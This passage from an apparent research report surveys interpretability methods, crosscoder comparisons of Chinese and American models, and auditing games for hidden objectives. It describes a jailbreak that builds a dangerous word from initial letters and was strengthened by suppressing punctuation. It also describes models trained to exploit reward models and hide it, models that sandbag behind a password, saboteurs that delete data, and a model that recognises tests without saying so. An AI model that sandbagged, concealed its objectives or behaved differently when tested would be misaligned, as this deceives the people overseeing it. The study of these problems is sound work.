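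The history of circuit tracing supports the commenter who stressed tools. In a review of circuits research published by Neuronpedia, Hanna and others noted that several groups had rebuilt the method. Outsiders could test it on models Anthropic had never studied, which would not have happened inside a closed network. Lucius's prediction is harder to judge from this case, because the method gives a satisfying account of only a quarter of prompts, far short of the understanding he had in mind.

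Soares's network would also be difficult to extend to a rival country, because members would have to trust each other's promises about what happens inside their laboratories. US export rules make private sharing harder, since they exempt open research but not work that stays confidential. The most cautious step Hobbhahn and Chan suggest is showing a draft to a few trusted people. If those people are in a rival country, this could be legally riskier than publishing the draft.

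### What laboratories have done since

Large developers have continued to release tools for circuit research. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) includes transcoders for the company's open-weight Gemma 3 models, and Neuronpedia added circuit tracing for them. OpenAI has released models trained to have mostly zero weights so that their circuits are easier to follow. Neuronpedia's list of releases includes both these models and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire have made a video course on attribution graphs together, which Neuronpedia presents as part of a wider collaboration between organisations.

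None of these releases covers the internals of a developer's best closed model. In practice, companies publish almost everything about open-weight models, including findings, and choose carefully what to publish about closed ones. They do this for commercial as well as safety reasons, and Chinese and American companies would not need a treaty to continue.

### What a finding gives away

Even a paper about methods can disclose how a company builds its models. Ameisen and colleagues used their 18-layer test model to show how a model completes an acronym. To make the example understandable, they had to explain that the model's tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, has a token that works like a Caps Lock key, so the model writes "DAG" as that token followed by "dag". They also mention that the model's first layer has no MLP. Neither detail is likely to help a competitor much, but a reader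 could not have learned either design choice from the formulas.

Some of Haiku's features respond to particular dangers, such as hidden backdoors in software, and are active mostly in ordinary text. Others respond to many kinds of harmful requests and are active mostly in conversations. When the researchers trained transcoders on data without conversations, they found very few refusal features. They suspect that the model learned about separate dangers from ordinary text, and that later training connected these to a general idea of a harmful request. A rival could use these findings to teach its own models to refuse harmful requests, which Americans would presumably welcome.

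A finding about a model's weakness is more sensitive because it can help someone improve an attack. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse, in which the user spelled a dangerous word with the first letters of a harmless phrase. They found that Haiku put the word together letter by letter without representing its meaning, and had begun to answer before it recognised the request. The graphs also suggested that Haiku was most likely to switch to refusing at the start of a new sentence, so they told it not to use punctuation, which made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

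Findings can also disclose capabilities unintentionally, a risk Guest and Williams warned about. Haiku shares more of its features across languages than a smaller model does, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that shared features are linked to ability. If they are right, an analyst with the same measurement for an unreleased model might be able to estimate its capability.

### Why a method needs a demonstration

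Companies could avoid all these disclosures by publishing formulas and code without results, but other researchers would then have little reason to believe the method works. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standard way to audit its experiments. They describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A later study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

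Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on what people discover with it. Without the results on Haiku, a Chinese laboratory would have known that circuit tracing worked on a small test model, but it would have had to train its own large transcoder to find out whether the method worked on a commercial one. It also would not have known to expect the method to fail on about three prompts in four.

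A developer can limit what it gives away by demonstrating a method on an older or weaker closed model, as Anthropic did with Haiku. Using an open-weight model is better because rivals can repeat the experiment. But the largest model in the circuit-tracer documentation has 27 billion parameters, while the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. A method that works on the smaller model might fail, or become too expensive, on the larger one.

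### The evidence Anthropic withheld from METR's readers

Anthropic divided publishable from confidential information differently for METR's November 2026 study of AI-assisted research at the company. The study was not about interpretability, but METR faced a similar problem because it wanted to publish conclusions based on confidential information. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR had the right to disclose when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

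In this case the conclusions were safe to publish, but details that might show competitors how to speed up their own research were not. A rule that methods are safe to publish and findings should stay secret would have been almost exactly wrong. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is a more useful guide to what the company withholds: commercially sensitive details, such as those about computing power and training, and information that could help malicious actors.

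A conclusion published without its evidence is harder to trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can see that METR and Anthropic may disagree, but they can't fully check who is right. Americans who know METR's record might trust its judgement anyway, but Chinese officials would have less reason to trust an American evaluator working under an agreement with the company it assesses.

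Evaluators do not always have to hide so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This may be because evidence that an agent could misbehave is less useful to a competitor than evidence about what makes research faster.

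### Sorting five results

Most cases can be decided by asking whether a rival could use the result to build better models, and whether it reveals something about a particular model that the rival could not find out alone. The table applies these two questions to five results, the last three of which are hypothetical.

| Result | Method or finding? | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for training a transcoder | Method | Share | Lets each country examine its own models, and similar code is already public |
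| Graph of how Qwen3-4B recalls a state capital | Finding | Share | Anyone can download the model and repeat the work |
| Explanation of a new jailbreak for a closed model | Finding | Share in part | Other developers may have the same weakness |
| Feature labels from an unreleased model | Finding | Withhold | The labels show what the model knows, including about dangerous subjects |
| A way to skip a fifth of any model's layers | Both | Withhold at first | Makes every developer's models cheaper to run and perhaps to train |

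Haiku's case suggests that a good explanation of the weakness behind a jailbreak can help an attacker find a prompt that exploits it, even if the developer withholds the original prompt until it has a fix. It would be safer to warn other developers privately first and publish the explanation later.

Withholding the way to skip layers might gain little. If skipping layers saved 20% of training compute, that would be worth about six weeks of progress at the sixfold yearly rate. A rival with the transcoder code could also look for the same shortcut in its own models. The leading country would be delaying the rival's discovery, and it might not know by how much.

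Feature labels may sometimes justify an exception. Suppose an American company found that its unreleased model had features for hiding its abilities from testers. A Chinese company training a similar model would need to know about this, and Americans would be safer if it did. The American company could look for the same features in an open-weight model and, if it found them, publish that result instead. If they appeared only in the unreleased model, the company could warn the Chinese company about them without sharing the rest of its labels, although the warning would reveal that its model had developed these features.

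## Comparing the insides of Chinese and American open-weight models

Researchers can examine a rival country's open-weight model without permission, so they can compare it with a model from their own country to find what only one of them has. They call this model diffing. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared two pairs of models, each with one American and one Chinese model. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in both Chinese models and a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama.

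### How a crosscoder compares two models

Programmers review an update by reading only the lines that changed. In 2018, a team at OpenAI proposed that safety reviewers do the same with neural networks, according to *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024).

Subtracting one model's activations from another's works only if the models are closely related. The fiftieth value in Llama's activations doesn't correspond to the fiftieth in Qwen's, and some models don't have the same number of activations.

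A crosscoder gets around this by learning one dictionary for both models. It reads the activations of models A and B on the same text, computes a single list of feature strengths, and uses that list to rebuild both sets of activations. Each feature i has one strength, zᵢ, but two directions, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. In the version that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues describe in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, training minimises

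‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖),

where each x is a real activation and each x̂ is the crosscoder's reconstruction. The last term discourages the use of many features, as in a sparse autoencoder. If only model A uses a feature, its direction in model B should shrink to almost nothing, so researchers look for features that have a long direction in one model and a short one in the other.

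Suppose both models process a sentence about a protest, and Llama's activation is (0, 3) while Qwen's is (3, 4). A shared feature for protests has the direction (0, 1) in Llama and (1, 0) in Qwen, with a strength of 3 in both. It rebuilds Llama's activation exactly but gives (3, 0) for Qwen, which leaves a squared error of 4² = 16. A feature that only Qwen has, with direction (0, 1) and strength 4, would remove that error.

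An ordinary crosscoder may never learn the Qwen feature, because its dictionary has room for only some of what the models represent. If another shared feature would reduce the error by 10 in each model, or 20 in total, training will favour it over a Qwen feature that reduces the error by only 16. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues identified this bias towards shared features, which makes a crosscoder worst at its intended task of finding differences between models.

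Crosscoders can also show differences that don't exist. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) compared a small Google model before and after chat training. The crosscoder found thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most were present in both versions at different strengths. The crosscoder's penalty on feature strengths caused the error, and most of the false differences disappeared when the researchers replaced it with a rule that keeps only the strongest features.

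### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong, a fellow at Anthropic, and Bricken, who works there, used the same rule and also divided up the dictionary. Of its 131,072 features, they reserved 5% for each model, or about 6,550, and let the models share the rest. They call this a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. It rebuilds each model's activation from that model's own features and the shared ones:

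x̂ᴬ = Σ zᵢdᵢᴬ, over the features reserved for A and the shared features;

x̂ᴮ = Σ zᵢdᵢᴮ, over the features reserved for B and the shared features.

Training then minimises

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + αU,

where U is a term that brings features back into use if they have stopped activating, and α is 0.03. In the protest example, the Qwen feature no longer has to compete with the shared feature that saves 20, because a place reserved for Qwen can't go to a shared feature.

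Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each comparison they collected 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, using equal amounts of web text and chatbot conversations. The models split text into tokens differently, so "1989" may be a single token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other. The researchers therefore matched the shortest runs of tokens that spelled the same text, and took the activation at the last token of each run.

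The work needed little computing power. Collecting the activations for one pair of models took three Nvidia H100 chips about a day, and training a crosscoder took one chip another day. The total was about 96 chip-hours, or less than $200 at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. Naming the features probably cost much more, since it took about 500,000 queries to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Export controls on chips would barely hinder a Chinese laboratory running the same comparison.

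### Checking that the differences are real

Nobody knows the full list of differences between Llama and Qwen, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data. They invented 2,048 concepts, gave each of two imaginary models 51 that the other lacked, and scrambled the directions in one of them to imitate a different design. The new crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the ordinary one, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, as it is for real models. It also usually produced more false positives, which the researchers accept because they think missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one.

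For real models, researchers devised an exclusivity score. They trained a separate translator to convert directions in one model into directions in the other, then steered one model with a feature and the other with its translation, using prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus that rating, so a higher score means the effects were less similar. One Llama feature made both models talk about mathematical vectors, so Claude rated the similarity 4 and the feature scored 2.

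The new crosscoder's reserved features scored 5 more often than the features that an ordinary crosscoder identified as exclusive. But a score of 5 can also mean that the translation failed. A Llama feature for floating islands got a 5 because Llama described a floating resort while Qwen repeated phrases about "the user". Features for hiking trails in Llama and leap years in Qwen also got the top score, though both models can presumably discuss both subjects. As Jiralerspong and Bricken point out, an exclusive feature is a representation that the other model lacks, which doesn't show that the other model is unfamiliar with the concept.

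### Political features on both sides

The table shows the three main results.

| Feature | Found in | When researchers strengthened it | When they weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model | The model produced pro-government propaganda | It discussed subjects it normally refuses, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre |
| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B | A balanced answer became a claim of American superiority | No notable effect |
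| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | The model refused harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | It attempted protected texts but mostly made them up |

Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to poorer countries. Strengthening any of these made the model bring up the Chinese government's position when answering an unrelated question.

Jiralerspong and Bricken measured the effects of the two main political features by writing 30 questions about China and 30 about the United States and having Claude rate the answers at different steering strengths. Strengthening the CCP feature made Qwen's answers more aligned with the party, and weakening it made them less aligned, while the text stayed coherent. The feature had almost no effect when translated into Llama. The American feature likewise changed Llama's answers but not Qwen's. When the researchers asked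 about other countries, the steered models still brought up the CCP or American greatness, so neither feature represents propaganda or national pride in general.

The evidence that a political feature affects the model's ordinary answers is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Without steering, Qwen refuses to discuss Tiananmen, and weakening its CCP feature changes that, so the feature helps to explain something users see. Llama's ordinary answer about the United States was balanced, and weakening its American exceptionalism feature had no notable effect. Steering can make Llama boast about America, but the experiment does not show that Llama tends to do so otherwise.

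The feature names can also mislead. Claude labelled the Qwen feature "terms and phrases related to Chinese human rights issues, political dissent, and persecution", based on the texts that activated it most strongly. Someone who saw only that label might think the feature represents criticism of the Chinese government. Jiralerspong and Bricken named it "CCP alignment" because of how the model behaved when they strengthened it. Both descriptions can be true, since a model has to recognise a sensitive subject before it can refuse to discuss it.

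Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, presents CCP alignment as the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss. But the US government had already measured the behaviour in DeepSeek's models, and Jiralerspong and Bricken write that earlier research had led them to expect the feature. Copyright refusal is a better example because they did not know about that difference beforehand.

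### Thousands of candidates

A comparison produces far more candidate features than anyone can check by hand. Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude label each one and flag those that might matter, using a list of concerns that included violence, deception and censorship.

| Features reserved for each model | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek model | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | about 6,550 | about 6,550 | about 6,550 | about 6,550 |
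| Active, with a reliable label | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Clear meaning and clear effect when steered | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Claude flagged 1,063 features, of which eight proved to be clear differences between the models. Most of the others concerned ordinary safety topics. Qwen had 51 supposedly exclusive hacking features and Llama had 35, yet both models refuse harmful requests in similar ways. The crosscoder may have failed to match features that mean the same thing, or the models may produce the same behaviour in different ways.

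The results also vary from one training run to the next. The researchers trained five crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, changing the number of reserved features or the random starting point. The CCP alignment feature appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but the Taiwan feature appeared in only two.

All four models are small, with 8 to 21 billion parameters. Anthropic wrote in March that it had not yet applied the method to frontier models. It did not include its own models because its fellows study only open-source ones.

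### Where the censorship comes from

DeepSeek made one of its models by training the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on answers from DeepSeek's own large reasoning model, R1-0528. Finding the same feature in this model and in Qwen is therefore not independent confirmation from a second Chinese company, because the feature could have come from Alibaba's model, from DeepSeek's answers or from both.

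The obvious next step would be to compare the DeepSeek model with the Qwen model it was built on, but the new crosscoder is weakest at comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. When Jiralerspong and Bricken tried it on such a pair, it tended to classify matching features as different. They make no claim about where the political features came from. A developer might have trained them in deliberately, or the model might have absorbed them from its training text.

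Other researchers have studied what DeepSeek's models write. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's visible reasoning with its final answers on 646 politically sensitive topics. Only 12 topics produced an error or an empty reply. Much more often, the model answered but left out material that had appeared in its reasoning, especially words to do with facts, transparency and governance. Counting only refusals would therefore have missed most of the censorship. The paper cites an earlier study that found a much higher rate of outright censorship in DeepSeek models built on Alibaba's Qwen. This fits the idea that some of the behaviour comes from Alibaba, although the two studies did not use identical questions.

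Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected prompts that R1 censors but other models answer, and examined how the censorship varies with topic, phrasing and language. They studied "local" censorship, which is built into the model itself. A company's website can also filter a chatbot's answers after the model has written them. People who download the weights avoid that filter, but not any censorship the model learned in training.

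Both studies examined only text. Steering adds evidence that text can't provide, because the researchers changed a single feature and saw the censorship change with it.

### How the US government tests Chinese models

The US government mostly judges Chinese models by their outputs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. It reported that the models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the American models it used for comparison.

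That December, CAISI published a test of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The figure was 7% in English and even lower in Spanish and Arabic.

Those percentages show how often the behaviour occurs and in which language, which the crosscoder results don't. Jiralerspong and Bricken's sample questions are all in English, so their results may understate how much the CCP feature matters to Chinese speakers. A researcher could combine the two methods by asking the same questions in both languages and checking whether the feature is stronger in Chinese. If it isn't, something else in the model probably accounts for the extra censorship.

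CAISI's evaluations moved away from politics in 2026. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered the model's abilities and cost, but not censorship, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

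For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), government researchers downloaded the weights of a model from another Beijing company and ran it on their own servers. They could have read its activations, but they published only tests of its outputs. This was sensible if they wanted to know how dangerous the model was at the time. An output test gives a score that anyone can compare across models, whereas a crosscoder gives thousands of candidate differences between models, most of them false.

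### What the releases of late 2026 allow

In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the strongest open-weight model once its weights were released. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until then. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), confirms that the weights became public in November. AISI counts safety research among the benefits of open weights but warns that developers can't recall a released model.

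Alibaba, by contrast, launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), so outsiders can't look for a CCP feature inside it. They can use the feature in Qwen3-8B to choose what to ask Qwen4-Max about, but Qwen4-Max has different weights, and Alibaba may have trained it differently on political subjects.

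Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had planned to release in July. Because one model was trained from the other, they suit a simpler method than a crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues subtracted a base model's activations from those of its chat version and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. The autoencoder accounted for 88% of the difference in the models' predictions, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits, or programs that take advantage of security holes. Researchers anywhere could now look for internal changes that match this account.

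Size is the main obstacle. At one byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro needs 3 terabytes of memory, so just loading it takes at least 38 chips with 80 GB each, while Qwen3-8B fits on one. Government institutes and large companies can afford that many chips, but few university groups can. Nobody knows whether the share of false candidates would rise or fall in a model more than 300 times as large.

Features found only in the stronger model could, in principle, also help a rival build a better model by hinting at the stronger model's training data or how it solves hard problems. The published comparisons offer little evidence of this, because the features they classify as exclusive to one model include many that both models almost certainly need. An engineer would learn more from running the stronger model and training on its answers, which open weights also make possible.

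Researchers can currently learn more from open weights about China's best models than about America's. A Chinese team can compare K3.1 Pro with GPT-OSS-20B or Llama but not with the newest models from Anthropic or OpenAI. The tools that Fudan and Alibaba researchers used on Llama and Gemma would also work for finding American political bias, though their research did not look for it.

### Evidence for trust or for accusations

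American politicians were using DeepSeek's censorship against it before anyone published the crosscoder results. In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on the CCP accused the company of covertly manipulating its results to match party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. When CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Politicians could easily cite an internal feature called "CCP alignment" in support of either argument, probably without the caveat that nobody has established its origin.

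Chinese officials could fairly object that an American company's model named the features, chose which ones to examine and graded the answers. On its scale for alignment with the Chinese government, politely refusing a sensitive question scored 3 out of 5, so the results mix refusals with propaganda. A crosscoder also measures each model against the other, not against a neutral standard. If two Chinese models both avoid discussing Tiananmen, CCP alignment might well appear among their shared features, and a search for differences would miss it. A comparison of two American models could hide American exceptionalism in the same way.

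Chinese laboratories can nevertheless repeat this work themselves, which is an advantage it has over most accusations. All four models and the training code are public, and a Chinese laboratory could use a Chinese model as the judge instead of Claude. If the CCP feature still appeared, it would be hard to dismiss as American bias. DeepSeek can't rerun some of CAISI's tests, because CAISI keeps them private, for good reasons.

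Jiralerspong and Bricken searched both Chinese and American models and reported American exceptionalism in Llama, which gives a reader in Beijing more reason to believe their study than one that examines only Chinese models. The study still doesn't build much trust in the models themselves, because a crosscoder that misses features can't show that a rival's model is harmless.

Political bias may be the worst subject for a first joint study, because the governments don't agree on what a neutral answer would be. They would find it easier to agree that a model should not contain a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one that other researchers had trained to repeat a hateful sentence whenever a certain marker appeared. About 90% of the features found only in the altered model related to that behaviour or its marker. They could compare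 the altered model with a closely related one that lacked the trigger, but an inspector of a foreign model may not have one. American and Chinese researchers could plant such triggers in small open-weight models and test whether the new crosscoder finds them when the only model available for comparison comes from another company.

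## Experiments in finding a model's hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret objective or habit, and others try to find it. The correct answer is known, unlike in a comparison of Qwen with Llama. The auditors usually have full access to the model and an honest host, so these games are the best available evidence of what an inspector could achieve under good conditions.

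### A model that played to its graders

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit reward models, the networks that score answers in place of human raters during reinforcement learning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reuses this version and describes how the model acquired the objective.

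In the first stage of training, the model read invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which supposedly found that all reward models share 52 biases. These ranged from harmless ones, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, to ones that could hurt people, such as scoring advice to see a doctor lower. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Auditors could easily notice chocolate in an omelette recipe, but to win they had to discover the objective behind all the odd behaviors.

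Four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. One team's failure is weak evidence that access made the difference, since that team may also have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams combined sparse autoencoders with behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

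AI auditors can repeat a game many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI auditor with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many auditors in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Ten independent runs at 13% would include at least one correct answer

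1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones.

Interpretability and data search were both key to these wins. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the sparse autoencoder helped only when its training text included the invented Oxford documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked as a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating passages, which an auditor with the data could do directly.

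Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with autoencoders trained only on general text, which did not reliably help in any version. The researchers found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias. Having more data to search didn't always help either. Auditors who could search only the first-stage texts did better than those who could search everything, because the second group assumed the problem came from later training and mostly looked there.

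### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A tool might work on Anthropic's model only because of how Anthropic trained it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built their target models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An inspector of a foreign model might look for a preference like that last one. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through documents describing it or through example conversations. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

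The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. A second AI wrote many different openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to keep its secret. The same technique did not help when the auditor had to write the openings itself, and the auditor never tried it in two thirds of those runs.

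The table shows how much the result depended on training. The middle column averages five tools that read or change activations.

| How the model learned | Reading internals, compared with chat alone | Best black-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, weaker training against confession | 6.7 points better | 86.6% success |
| Documents, stronger training against confession | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% success |
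| Conversations, weaker training against confession | Within a point | Modest gains |
| Conversations, stronger training against confession | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better than chat |

Interpretability helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. With the best black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and none of the tools that read a model's internals helped the auditor find this.

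A tool can also make an auditor worse. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried steering the models towards honesty, the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, which wasted the auditor's time. In another case, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, and the auditor responded by asking general questions about puzzles.

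AuditBench can't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none, because every model in it has one. If an inspector made ten guesses about the hidden behavior of a model without one, all ten would be wrong.

### Models that pretend to be weak

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that sandbag, or hide their abilities during tests. If a model sandbags, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. Britain's AISI included models that were not sandbagging in its auditing game and let the team that prepared the models try to counter the auditors.

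A red team prepared five models, also based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, which let the referee confirm that they still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them strange habits to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. In a second phase, it had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

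Most of the first-phase errors came from relying too much on transcripts and prompting. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger on many different tasks, but they also raised false alarms, and the team had trouble knowing when to trust their results. After the game, Taylor and colleagues got promising results from sparse autoencoders, but they already knew which models were sandbagging, so this is poor evidence that the tool would have changed the outcome. With so few models and a single blue team, the game can't give reliable detection rates.

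The most useful technique was to train each model briefly on a correct answer to a test question. One example was enough to restore every sandbagger's full performance. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement was not proof of sandbagging. An inspector who wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, but would need the host's permission to retrain a copy of the model.

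Much of the difficulty comes from models concealing their objectives. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). The saboteurs deleted data and broke code, but nobody had trained them to evade an audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a researcher then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly without interpretability tools.

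The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The evidence against the other two, which included open statements of intent, was in individual transcripts and got lost when the agent summarised thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

### Putting activations into words

Newer tools use one language model to describe another's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to take activations as input and answer questions about them, such as what secret word the other model is hiding. The oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three kinds of secret. Training it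 for a 70-billion-parameter model took only 90 chip-hours.

A question can put an idea into the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that works without questions. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a short text z. The second reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ(z). Training adjusts both to minimise

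‖h − ĥ(z)‖².

In the example of the fainting patient, the activation was (7, 1, 2). If the text mentioned medicine and French but left out the agreement with the patient, the second part would rebuild (3, 4, 2), with an error of 4² + 3² = 25. Mentioning the agreement would remove that error, so training favours the fuller text. But adding an invented name for the patient would not change the error if the second part did not use it. The real tool does invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its broad themes are more reliable than its specifics, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several tokens.

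Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a tool that describes a model's activations in words. The test used the model from the March 2025 game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read a description of the model's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". The paper reports that, without seeing any training data, auditors found the model's hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

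This is the clearest gain from interpretability in any of these games, because the auditor could not have been searching the data by another route. The auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the researchers read the activations at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When they read a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the motive. An inspector facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

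Training the tool for longer doesn't solve this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that scores on every test rose early in training, but some then fell even as the rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals. They reduced false claims by adding a short final stage in which another model checked the text. Reading several layers at once also helped with some secrets. Neither change improved the tool's ability to detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is close to what an auditor most wants to know.

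### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic uses these tools on models it is about to release and publishes some results in system cards, its reports on how it tested each model. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the result as "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. The model may therefore be somewhat less safe in ordinary use than in tests. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would be equally suspicious of real attempts.

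Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later measured how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without mentioning it in writing. They converted the activations at 50 random tokens in each of the model's responses into text, and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 texts referred to a test. This flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Anthropic reports a rate below 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

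The comparison with ordinary use matters because 50 chances make false alarms likely. If the tool wrongly mentioned a test for just one token in a thousand, it would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

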